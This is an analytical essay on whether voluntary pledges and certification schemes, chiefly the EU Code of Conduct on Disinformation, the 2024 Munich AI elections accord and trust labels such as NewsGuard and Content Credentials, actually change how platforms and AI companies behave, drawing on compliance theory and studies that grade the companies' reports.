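# Do voluntary pledges and certification change how platforms, publishers and AI companies behave?

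## What pledge-and-certify schemes are, and what would count as a change in behaviour

In February 2024, technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), promising to help keep AI-made fakes from deceiving voters in that year's elections. They said they would be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic images, audio and video made with their tools. This information would act as a hidden marker that lets software recognise AI-made content.

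It is hard to say what would break that promise. A company that marked pictures from one product but not another could say it was working toward the goal, and one that marked nothing could say marking was not yet appropriate. An outsider could generate a few hundred pictures and count how many carry the marker, but the accord gives no figure to compare the count with. Even if the marker did turn up, the company might have planned to add it long before the Munich meeting.

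In a pledge-and-certify scheme, companies or other bodies (the signatories) make a public promise, and someone, often the signatory itself, then declares that they have kept it. Most of the evidence on whether such schemes change anything comes from the EU's code on disinformation, the Munich accord, and trust labels, which are marks that show users a source's rating or certification, or where a piece of content came from.

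### The EU code on disinformation

The code dates from 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as the world's first voluntary self-regulatory instrument for online platforms. Under self-regulation, companies write the rules and apply them to themselves. The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) reproduces a definition of disinformation as false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. The code also covers falsehoods that people share in good faith, covert influence campaigns and foreign interference.

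Brookings, a Washington research institute, counted 21 commitments in the first version. The European Commission reviewed that version in 2020 and found gaps. In its 2021 guidance, which it summarised in *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice*, the Commission asked for firmer commitments, more consistent application across platforms and countries, and clear performance indicators. The signatories and many newcomers then redrafted the code themselves, and 34 of them signed the result on 16 June 2022. The Commission counted 44 commitments and 128 measures in it. A measure is one specific step that a platform may subscribe to or decline. The current *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* has 43 commitments and 128 measures.

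Each signatory to the code files a subscription document listing the commitments and measures it accepts for each of its services. It may decline a measure as irrelevant to its services if it explains why, and it may drop one later after discussing the change with the Task-force. This is a committee of signatories and regulators, chaired by the Commission, that decides by consensus. Signatories report on set items for the measures, some described in words and others given as numbers, often country by country. The largest platforms report every six months and everyone else once a year, and the reports go on a public website, the Transparency Centre. The code has no penalty of its own, and a signatory that wants to leave notifies the Task-force.

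Because platforms can decline individual measures, outsiders can learn rather little about what a platform promised from its signing the code. In 2022 the campaign group Avaaz complained, in *EU Disinformation Code*, that almost all the large platforms had refused to show users indicators of how trustworthy a news source is. In 2025 major platforms also cut back their fact-checking commitments, as Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe.

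Since 1 July 2025 the disinformation code has been backed by a law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Article 45 provides for voluntary codes that help to apply the law, and the Commission recognised the disinformation code as one of these at the signatories' request. All the major platforms except X agreed to the change, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. The arrangement is now co-regulation, in which companies still write the rules but a law or a regulator backs them.

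According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark when judging whether one of these platforms has met its legal duty to reduce risks, and considers that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce them. Signing remains voluntary, but platforms that don't sign still have the legal duty.

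The audit under the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* has a weakness, because the audited company gives the auditors the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The drafters expected these benchmarks to differ between companies. In March 2026, platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering the second half of 2025. New members are still joining, including QuotaClimat, a French organisation that works on climate information, which signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

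### The Munich accord

Twenty companies signed the accord at its launch on 16 February 2024, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* now lists 27. They made eight commitments: to develop technology for marking and detecting AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive fakes on their platforms, deal with those they found, share methods with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

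The pledge covers only convincing fake audio, video and images that depict candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It excludes text, as well as models meant mainly for business customers. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, criticised the omission of text because fraudsters and election manipulators had already used chatbots. The commitments are also worded cautiously. Signatories are "seeking to appropriately address" the fakes they detect, and "continuing to engage" with civil society.

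The accord sets no reporting date or numerical target and gives no auditor a role. The Munich Security Conference convenes meetings and coordinates the signatories but does not inspect them. The Brennan Center's review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), found that without agreed metrics, the companies' accounts were so uneven that outsiders often could not judge them. The accord is therefore nearly pure self-regulation. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes a recent counterpart in frontier AI and contrasts its self-policing with European law.

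The commitments ran "through 2024", and no renewal appears to have followed. The convener's page keeps the 2024 title and lists no event after a round table in February 2025. In March 2026 the American senator Mark Warner wrote to AI companies about the coming midterm elections. He named the accord among the industry's earlier voluntary efforts and invited new public commitments (Warner, 2026). Three months later two dozen civil society groups signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). It asks companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections, which suggests they had not already done so.

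Separate company plans replaced the accord, to the extent that anything did. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) discusses three of them.

### Trust labels

A label presents a promise directly to readers, and usually an organisation other than the source vouches for it. At NewsGuard, an American company, journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. Sites don't have to agree to be scored, so a NewsGuard score is closer to a restaurant inspection than to a pledge. It changes behaviour only if publishers alter their practices to earn a better score.

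The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, fits the pledge-and-certify pattern better. A publisher answers a standard set of questions about its ownership and editorial methods and publishes the answers. It may then have an outside body audit them and issue a certificate.

Content Credentials are signed data attached to a file that record how the file was made, under an industry standard called C2PA. Software checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but a valid credential doesn't show that the image gives a true impression. A missing credential doesn't prove much either because, as the Brennan Center pointed out, anyone can strip the credential from an image in seconds.

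The labels are linked to the other two schemes. NewsGuard, Reporters Without Borders and Adobe, a leading backer of Content Credentials, have all signed the EU code. Platforms that sign up to the relevant measures promise to let users see trust marks from independent third parties and to support provenance standards such as C2PA. Trust-mark providers promise to apply published, apolitical criteria equally to all sources and to hear from publishers before rating them. In Munich, the companies named C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark as possible ways to meet their first commitment.

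| Scheme | Who wrote the promise or standard | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The signatories, following Commission guidance | Signatories report on themselves; since July 2025 auditors also examine the largest platforms | No penalty in the code; for the largest platforms, a poor record can count against them under the DSA |
| Munich accord | The companies | Nobody with a formal role | Bad publicity at most |
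| NewsGuard | NewsGuard; the publisher promises nothing | NewsGuard's journalists | A lower public score |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Media organisations that Reporters Without Borders brought together | An outside certifier, if the publisher seeks a certificate | No certificate |
| Content Credentials | The C2PA industry coalition | Software that reads the signature | The credential shows as invalid or does not appear |

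### Reporting, action and outcome

A company can keep a pledge by reporting what it did, by doing what it promised, or by achieving the result the pledge was meant to bring about. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and studies of compliance often measure only one.

A platform that signs up to Measure 21.1 of the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, for example, pledges to help users benefit from the work of independent fact-checkers. It might label a post that they have rated false, or show a notice to someone about to share it. If it works with fact-checkers to label content, it also pledges to tell users about the ratings in all the EU's languages.

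The platform keeps this promise at the level of reporting when it publishes the items the measure calls for, including the fact-checkers it works with, the languages they cover and the number of labels it applied. To find out whether it kept the promise at the level of action, someone would have to collect posts that fact-checkers have rated false and count how many carry a label. The platform's own total isn't enough, because 100,000 labels is a good performance if 120,000 posts called for one but a poor one if ten million did. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, since the signatories also agreed to supply baseline figures that put their fact-checking numbers in context.

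The outcome is that fewer people believe the false posts or pass them on. The code also has a reporting item on how labels affect re-sharing. But sharing of most posts falls with age anyway, so a platform that adds its label on the third day can report a drop even if the label had no effect.

A platform's reporting may not reflect how much it has done. It can file a complete and honest report of having done very little, or it can act without reporting it and so score poorly on a scorecard based on company statements. The Brennan Center put silence and inaction in a single category, "failure to report/no progress". That was reasonable given the information it had, but readers can't tell which companies failed to act and which only failed to report.

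The EU code is most detailed on reporting and least developed on outcomes. In 2022 its signatories promised a first set of "structural indicators" within nine months, to measure how much disinformation circulates on each service and across the EU. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators were still urging platforms to fill gaps in their reports and supply the data needed to develop and measure these indicators, according to a notice carried by Press Club Brussels.

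### The additional effect

The additional effect of a pledge is the part of a company's behaviour that would not have happened without it. Even if a platform reports fully and labels what it said it would label, and false posts spread less, the pledge may have changed nothing, because the platform might have done the same anyway.

The Munich accord shows how large this problem can be. Its signatories wrote that they would "continue to build upon" efforts already under way. In statements the Munich Security Conference (2024) published at the launch, TikTok's representative spoke of building on continued investment, and Google's said the company had supported election integrity for years. The Brennan Center observed that half the companies had made the same or very similar promises to the Biden administration the summer before. If one of them introduced a watermark in mid-2024, the cause might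 have been the accord, the earlier White House pledge, the company's own plans or pressure from legislators.

The accord may still have had an effect. A company can describe new spending as something it already did, and a public promise may protect a programme that managers would otherwise have cut. OpenAI's plan for the 2026 midterms is just as hard to interpret. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* described the plan as building on the 2024 commitments, and noted that parts of it repackaged earlier announcements, such as a watermarking partnership from the week before. The accord may have set a lasting expectation, or OpenAI may have had its own reasons all along.

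The obvious remedy is to compare signatories with companies that did not sign, but companies choose whether to sign, and those that do may differ from the rest to begin with. The gap between the two groups therefore has two parts:

observed gap = (what signatories do − what they would have done without signing) + (what signatories would have done without signing − what non-signatories do)

The first bracket is the additional effect on the signatories, and the second is selection. Suppose signatories mark 60 percent of their AI-made images and other companies mark 30 percent. If the signatories would have marked 50 percent without the pledge, the pledge accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap and selection for the other 20. However, nobody observes how many images the signatories would have marked without the pledge.

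Differences in which companies sign can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. A company that already meets a pledge's terms can sign without changing anything, which makes the scheme look more effective than it is. But a lightly checked scheme may attract the companies that most need its good name, a tendency known as adverse selection. Signatories can then look no better than outsiders even if the pledge has improved their behaviour. X's conduct suggests that a scheme's terms affect who joins. It signed the Munich accord, which had no auditor, but did not join the other major platforms in accepting audits under the EU code. This is weak evidence, though, because X is only one company and has many other quarrels with regulators.

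Platforms that sign the EU code also choose which of its measures to commit to. A platform can commit only to the steps it already takes and truthfully report that it keeps every promise. A high compliance rate may then reflect promises that were easy to keep.

Platforms could do more to measure one part of this. In the code they undertake, "insofar as possible", to report the causal effects of design changes meant to slow the spread of disinformation. A platform can estimate how labels affect users by showing the labels to a random half of them and not to the rest. The same method can't measure how the code affects the platform, because the whole company signs and no unsigned part is left for comparison.

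A partial substitute is to compare how the same platform behaves inside and outside the European Economic Area, because the code applies only to services there. But the DSA is also European law, so for the period since it took effect, this comparison cannot separate the code's influence from the DSA's.

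## Why a company might keep a promise that no one can enforce

Companies sign the Munich accord and the EU code, and report doing at least part of what they promised, although neither agreement has a penalty of its own. Economists and political scientists have studied such pledges for decades, mostly in environmental programmes whose members promise to do more than the law requires. Their theories differ on why companies sign, and so on what an outsider can infer from a signature.

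### Membership as a brand

The political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, start from the premise that some customers, investors and regulators would gladly reward a company for doing more than the law asks, but can't tell which companies do. A company's own promise does little to convince them because the company can drop its policy whenever it likes. No single company can change a programme's rules so easily, so membership can work as a brand that shows outsiders which companies to reward. Economists call such a brand a club good because many members can use it at once without weakening it, and the programme can keep non-members from using it. The main cost of membership is the cost of following the rules.

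The bargain breaks down if companies can enjoy the brand without following the rules. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies, or "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. For the largest platforms, the EU code now has audits, disclosure and, through the DSA, some form of sanctions. The Munich accord has only a loose promise to keep the public informed, so according to the club theory, its brand should have been worth little to anyone who read the terms.

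Strict rules make a programme's brand more valuable, but they also cost more to follow and deter companies from joining. Size helps up to a point because more people recognise a large programme, but once every company joins, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Nearly every major platform is in the EU code, so membership is of little use in judging which of them behaves best.

Someone also has to provide the reward. Potoski and Prakash point out that outsiders may punish a company for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining. The company then has a reason to sign, so that its name isn't missing from the list, but no reason to do anything afterwards.

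### When a signature is informative

Outsiders can learn something from a company's signature only if signing is a greater burden for companies that won't act on the pledge than for those that will. If signing takes little more than a press release, both kinds of company will sign.

Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), in *Using the Threat of Scrutiny*, argue that publishing a list of members can deter insincere companies from joining what they call commit-and-report programmes. Companies that join make a public promise and must later file progress reports, much as under the EU code before the audits. Activists have a reason to look harder at companies on the list, and so do sincere members, who don't want others to damage the programme's reputation. A company with something to hide would rather avoid that attention. In the paper's data on the United Nations Global Compact, a programme of this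 kind for responsible business, companies with a history of misleading disclosure were less likely to join.

Adverse selection predicts the opposite for lightly checked schemes, that the companies with the worst records will be the most eager to join. The usual example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members polluted more than non-members. The two predictions are compatible because they assume different amounts of scrutiny.

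In symbolic adoption, a company's policy team signs a pledge and its press office announces it, but the engineers who would have to build the tool carry on as before. This can happen without deceit. Potoski and Prakash note that some companies, especially small ones, break promises because they lack the staff or knowledge to keep them. Technical help may do a good deal for such companies, while a bigger penalty does little.

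A sociological school of thought puts less weight on penalties. On this view, a programme works because professionals in the same industry meet, learn from one another and come to share a sense of what a decent company does. The EU code's Task-force and the Munich signatories' promise to share methods both fit this view. If it is right, a scheme with no penalty could still change behaviour, though probably slowly.

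### Heading off a law

Companies may also keep promises because they fear legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model voluntary restraint as a way to stop citizens from seeking regulation. The argument depends on the expense of campaigning for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and the campaign for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, citizens gain 6 by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies voluntarily deliver improvements worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign costs, so citizens don't campaign.

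The companies in this example do improve, but by less than the law would have made them. Companies do more when their opponents are better organised. If the campaign cost 9 instead of 4, improvements worth a little over 1 would be enough to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in American data. They measured the threat of regulation by the growth of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat was greater.

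Unlike the citizens in this story, real citizens often know only what companies have promised, not what they have done. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. These programmes did require something of companies, so the result doesn't show that signing a pledge alone would have the same effect. But it does give an industry a reason to get every company to sign and to keep the pledge undemanding.

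Another difficulty is that a company benefits from the absence of a law whether or not it helped to prevent one, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie see the same problem in users' trust in the internet, a shared resource that any one platform can run down for its own profit. They compared earlier attempts at self-regulation in films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline booking systems. They tentatively conclude, from what they admit is a small sample, that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government rules.

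### Eighty measures

A small calculation shows how rewards and penalties affect signing a pledge differently from carrying it out. Suppose a company can sign any of 80 measures. Signing one earns it goodwill worth 1. Carrying one out costs an amount *c*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 4 across the measures, so 20 cost less than 1, another 20 cost between 1 and 2, and so on.

If the company signs a measure and doesn't act, it faces an expected penalty *p*, even if no court is involved. *p* is the chance that someone exposes the broken promise multiplied by the damage the exposure would do. If exposure would do 5 units of damage to the company's reputation and outsiders catch one broken promise in ten, *p* is 0.5.

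For each measure, the company compares three options:

- staying out, which is worth 0;
- signing and acting, which is worth 1 − *c*;
- signing and not acting, which is worth 1 − *p*.

The company could also act without signing, but that would cost *c* and earn nothing. Once it has signed, it acts if *c* is less than *p*, because acting then costs less than risking exposure. It signs if either signing and acting or signing and not acting is worth more than 0.

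With a penalty of 0.5, signing a measure without carrying it out is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is better than not signing, whatever the measure costs, so the company signs all 80. It carries out only those that cost less than 0.5, which are 0.5/4, or one eighth, of the total, or 10 measures.

With a penalty of 0.9, the company still gains 0.1 by signing up to a measure it won't carry out, so it again signs all 80. It now carries out every measure that costs less than 0.9, which is 0.9/4 of the 80, or 18.

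With a penalty of 2, signing up to a measure and not carrying it out is worth −1, so the company no longer signs up to anything it doesn't intend to do. Signing and acting is worth 1 − *c*, so it is worthwhile only when the measure costs less than 1. A quarter of the measures do, so the company signs up to those 20 and carries them all out, since each costs less than the penalty for neglecting it.

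| Expected penalty | Measures signed | Measures carried out | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

As the penalty rises from 0.9 to 2, the company drops three quarters of its promises but carries out two more measures than before. Judged by the number of signatures, the scheme would seem to have collapsed, while the share of promises kept would exaggerate the improvement. The same arithmetic applies if the 80 are companies with one promise each. Neither the number of signatories nor the length of a code measures its effect, and a platform that withdraws from measures, as several did from fact-checking in 2025, may or may not be doing less.

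More generally, if signing brings a benefit *b* and the penalty is *p*, the company carries out 20 measures times the smaller of *b* and *p*. Once the penalty exceeds the benefit, raising it further has no effect. With a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 3, the company still carries out 20 measures, while doubling the benefit to 2 would raise the number to 40. But if the penalty were only 0.5, no benefit, however large, would raise the number above 10, because the company could collect the benefit without acting. Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib (2024) reach a related result with a more elaborate model in *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?*. They find that, under certain conditions, companies in the model exaggerate their environmental record more as investors care more about the environment.

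Adverse selection appears when companies differ in how much they need a good reputation. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 1.2, a company that gains 1 from each signature signs up to 20 measures and carries them all out. A company with a tarnished reputation, which gains 1.5 from each signature, signs up to all 80, carries out the 24 that cost less than 1.2 and breaks the other 56 promises.

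The calculation can also include measures the company would have taken anyway. Suppose the costs run from −1 to 3, so that 20 of the measures save the company money. At a penalty of 2, it pledges 40 measures and carries out all of them, but the scheme is still responsible for only 20.

Companies that go quiet under pressure are not always the worst ones. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) examines a company that can publish its environmental successes while hiding its failures, and an activist who punishes it for doing so. A larger expected penalty reduces this selective disclosure. But companies with a poor reputation tend to respond by publishing everything, because they have much to gain from showing any success. Companies with a good reputation and incomplete knowledge of their own performance tend to stop publishing, because people already think well of them and publishing a success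 isn't worth the risk of being punished.

### What the calculation leaves out

The company above weighs each promise separately, but breaking one can also damage trust in the others. Suppose a single exposure wiped out the goodwill from every measure the company had signed, and outsiders still caught only one broken promise in ten. If the company broke 70 promises, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding exposure. It would do best to sign 20 measures and keep all of them, just as it does when the penalty is 2. Occasional checks could then be enough if the public treats one broken promise as a reason to doubt the rest. If people forget each scandal within a week, the original calculation is more accurate.

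In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model two teams racing to build a dominant AI system. In every round, a team can take safety precautions, or skip them to save the cost and move faster, at the risk of a disaster that destroys its winnings. If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast, the teams in the model do better overall by skipping them when the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent. When it is above about 78 percent, teams come to take precautions without outside intervention. Between those figures, both teams would be better off if both took precautions, but competition pushes them not to.

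Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge that takes effect only if the other team makes it too. A team that openly refuses goes unpunished, but if a team pledges and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. In the middle range, this produced more safety than punishment alone, and it didn't discourage useful risk-taking where the danger was low. A company in such a race has a motive missing from the 80-measure calculation, since its own promise secures its rival's restraint. However, the result depends on someone being able to detect cheating and punish it.

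The calculation's most serious omission for the schemes in this field is vague promises. When a promise is qualified by a phrase like the Munich accord's "as appropriate", the expected penalty for breaking it is close to zero, so by this calculation a company will sign everything and carry out almost nothing that costs money. The calculation also takes the 80 measures as given, but the companies themselves wrote the EU code and the Munich accord, and had every reason to prefer wording that no one could hold them to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) accordingly calls for clearly defined commitments that the public can verify.

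### Predictions the evidence can test

If expected penalties drive behaviour, a scheme that gains auditors or legal force should lose signatures, but companies should keep a larger share of their promises and do at least as much as before. If signatures fall and practice doesn't change, the companies were probably dropping promises they had never kept. If signatures and action both fall, that would count against the simple version of the theory.

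Adverse selection implies that companies that join lightly checked schemes behaved worse than other companies before they joined, and that this difference shrinks or reverses where checking is strict. To test this, researchers need to know how companies behaved before they signed.

If a company adopts a pledge only symbolically, there should be a gap between what it reports and what it does. The gap should be widest for measures that are expensive or hard for outsiders to test, and narrow for promises specific enough that anyone with a laptop can check them.

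The theory of heading off a law and the sociological account differ most clearly in how they predict companies will behave over time. If companies are trying to prevent legislation, they should do more when a law looks likely and less once the threat passes. If they are following shared professional norms, their behavior should improve gradually, without any change in how compliance is checked, and the improvement should outlast the political pressure that brought them together.

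## Scoring companies on what they report, and asking those the pledges were meant to help

If companies adopt pledges only symbolically, their reports should look better than their conduct. Most studies of compliance score the reports, because anyone can read them, while outsiders can rarely see what a platform does internally. Some researchers have also asked fact-checkers, academics and media-literacy experts, whom the EU code was meant to help, what the platforms did for them.

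### Grading 859 pages

In early 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X) published their first reports under the 2022 version of the EU code. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) grades these reports. They total 859 pages, but all five companies used the same template, so readers can compare their answers question by question.

Mündges and Park graded each measure separately, because they considered the code's commitments too broad to grade and the individual reporting items too small. For each measure, a coder noted whether the platform had left out any of the descriptive information requested, and whether any numbers were missing or came from an unsuitable method. Each answer then received an overall grade of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The coder could mark a measure as not applicable if it didn't fit the service, such as a rule on political advertising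 for a platform that sells none.

Two coders independently graded each section. When they disagreed, Mündges and Park reread the report and settled the grade themselves. They acknowledge that this makes the grades less subjective but does not remove all subjectivity.

| Company | Average grade | Measures missing some numbers | Measures missing some description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
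| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 64% | 55% |

The coders marked an answer as missing information if it skipped part of the question or gave a European total without the national figures. The 55 percent therefore doesn't mean that platforms left more than half of the questions blank.

Twitter came close to doing that. Its report had many empty sections, and much of the rest seemed to come straight from its website. It received the lowest grade on every measure and left the code in May 2023. Without Twitter, the average rises from 1.9 to 2.0, so a code's average can improve when its worst member leaves, even if no other company writes a better report.

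Some of the other companies' answers were off topic. In response to the template's question about tools for media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its warning labels that "we know this program is working" but gave little evidence.

The companies' figures were often worse than their written answers. Companies are meant to report what they did about each of the 12 manipulation tactics listed in the template, such as buying fake followers. Microsoft gave figures for four and argued that it couldn't compute the other eight. Mündges and Park replied that people can use most of those eight on LinkedIn, and that other companies had reported on some of them. Microsoft's method also undercounted fake followers, because it counted each fake account only once, even though one account can follow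 hundreds of pages.

TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067 percent of its monthly active users, while Meta estimated about 5 percent for its own platforms. On a service with 100 million users, those rates would mean 6,700 and five million fake accounts. The two companies may have counted different things, but Mündges and Park called TikTok's figure implausibly low. They didn't investigate it, because their study graded the reports without testing whether the contents were true, and a reader can't work out the correct figure from a report alone.

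### Later rounds

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) graded the companies' reports for the first half of 2024. They worked for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media-literacy groups. Their study covered seven services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking. Two reviewers per service answered a list of questions, many about their own country. For warning labels, they checked whether the platform had stated how many it applied in that country and whether they could verify the figure.

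Each company then received a grade of low, partial or high for each commitment. Of the 32 grades in the summary, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low, and eight of the low ones went to Microsoft. The grades are a little uncertain, since the summary rates TikTok's reporting on media literacy "high" and the detailed chapter rates it "partial".

These grades can't be compared with those for 2023, because the scale, the reviewers and the choice of commitments all changed. But the complaints are much the same, as Botan and Meyer again found few national figures and little information on how users responded to the tools.

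The two teams also differed on what counts as evidence. Google pays into the European Media and Information Fund and cites this as support for fact-checkers. Mündges and Park objected that fact-checking is only one of the fund's four areas, and that Google hadn't stated how many agreements its money funded in each country. Botan and Meyer also noted the lack of national detail, but they counted the fund in Google's favour when they gave the company a high grade for cooperating with fact-checkers.

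The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 60 fact-checking organisations, had a much lower opinion of YouTube. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) covers the reports for the second half of 2024 and states that YouTube never took any real steps towards its fact-checking commitments. YouTube had once reported agreements with "EU-based" fact-checking organisations that turned out to work in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia.

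EFCSN has an interest here, because some of its members work for platforms under contract and would like more such work. But Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, later gave a similar account. In September 2025 it told a US House of Representatives committee that YouTube, unlike other large platforms, had not run a programme that selects and pays fact-checkers to support moderation. Botan and Meyer's high grade covered Google's search engine and YouTube together, and the search engine did display fact-checks prominently at the time. Even so, anyone relying on the combined grade would have been misled about YouTube.

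According to EFCSN, Microsoft mentioned its agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times in one report and presented a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service as coverage for most of Europe. EFCSN objected that this was not real cooperation. In its next report, Microsoft wrote that Bing had agreements with "independent organizations" but gave no names or numbers. The criticism probably got rid of a misleading claim, but readers had less information than before.

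There were some small improvements. When TikTok extended its fact-checking programme to Albania, Kosovo, Moldova and Serbia, it named the organisation responsible for each country. For most other countries, it still listed its partners and the places covered without showing which partner covered which place. LinkedIn at least kept publishing the number of posts and other items its fact-checkers reviewed, even though that number fell from 252 in its first report to 146 and then 106.

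EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) extends the series to the first half of 2025. Google and Microsoft had by then withdrawn from the code's fact-checking commitments, so EFCSN reviewed only Meta and TikTok. Google and Microsoft thereby avoided the bad review they would have received if they had stayed signed up to the commitments but done little to meet them.

Meta's figures for that period show how hard it is to track a trend using a company's own numbers. Meta reports how often people abandon sharing a post after seeing a fact-checking warning. In the first half of 2024, the rate was 46 percent on Facebook and 43 percent on Instagram. A year later it was between 53 and 66 percent, depending on the country, and EFCSN took this as a sign that the programme works. But EFCSN also noticed that the two platforms now had identical rates in every country, which suggests that Meta had pooled their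 data. Pooling alone can't explain the increase, but Meta may have changed other parts of the calculation too. The number of labelled items on Instagram also fell from 2.2 million to 880,000 in six months, and Meta didn't explain why.

Reporting under the code did not clearly improve between early 2023 and mid-2025. Companies dropped several inflated claims, but tended to replace them with vaguer statements or not replace them at all. The March 2026 reports, the first since the code became part of the DSA system, are a better test of whether legal backing helps. *The Great Retreat* came out the same month but reviewed the previous round of reports.

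A legal duty to report doesn't by itself produce good data. The DSA requires platforms to file transparency reports separate from those under the code, and the Commission recently introduced a standard format for them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the results for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave contradictory information in different filings.

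### The companies' reasons

Google said in its report that the fact-checking commitments were "not relevant, practicable or appropriate for its services". Microsoft argued that Bing, as a search engine, doesn't host user content, and that the commitments were out of proportion to the risk on LinkedIn. Meta remained signed up, but wrote that it would continue to assess whether the fact-checking chapter applied to Facebook and Instagram.

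EFCSN answered that the code contains provisions specifically for search engines and that Microsoft had helped negotiate them. It also pointed out that under the code, platforms should sign up to whatever is "pertinent and relevant" to their services, and that the code doesn't mention proportion. In its earlier reports, Google had presented fact-checking as an important part of its work against disinformation.

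LinkedIn has a stronger case than EFCSN acknowledges. *The Great Retreat* itself cites a study led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, which found misinformation in about 2 percent of LinkedIn posts on topics of public interest, compared with about 20 percent on TikTok. Botan and Meyer also advise readers to consider the risk profile of Microsoft's services alongside its low grades. Scoring every service against the same requirements will be harsh on those with few problems.

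Google and EFCSN also disagreed about the box that used to display fact-checks in search results. Google removed it in 2025, saying people didn't use it often. EFCSN replied that, by Google's own count, the box had shown fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months in the EU alone. Both may be right, because 120 million is small for a search engine of Google's size. Google didn't publish the data behind its decision.

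EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group in Brussels, attributes such disputes to the code, which never defines success or failure. It argues that the number of labels or deleted posts measures a platform's activity, and that the code should have set independently verified targets. Without such targets, graders can check whether a company answered the question, but have no agreed standard for judging whether it did enough.

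### Three chances to report on the Munich accord

The signatories of the Munich accord had no template or deadline for reporting, so the Brennan Center based its scorecard on three occasions when they could describe their work. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024 to ask what they had done. Progress updates appeared on the accord's website in September. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories, and 12 replied.

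Warner had more success, since 85 percent of the companies gave him some information. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, and companies may have more reason to answer a legislator than a policy institute. Only six companies reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments across the three occasions and 75 percent in their replies to Warner.

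The Brennan Center rated each commitment on three occasions as met, partly met or not met, and kept the best rating. It accepted the companies' statements as true and did not test them, for example by generating images with their tools and looking for the promised markers, as other researchers have done.

According to the methods appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't sent a report on that occasion. The other 34.5 percent were for commitments that a company left out of a report it did send. Most of these ratings therefore reflect a missing report, which breaks the accord's promise of openness but not necessarily its other promises.

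Google's rating for educating the public depended on how much detail it gave. In its update for the accord's website, Google said in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated the commitment as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google listed election information panels, €25 million for media-literacy programmes and support for a global fact-checking fund, and the same commitment was rated as met.

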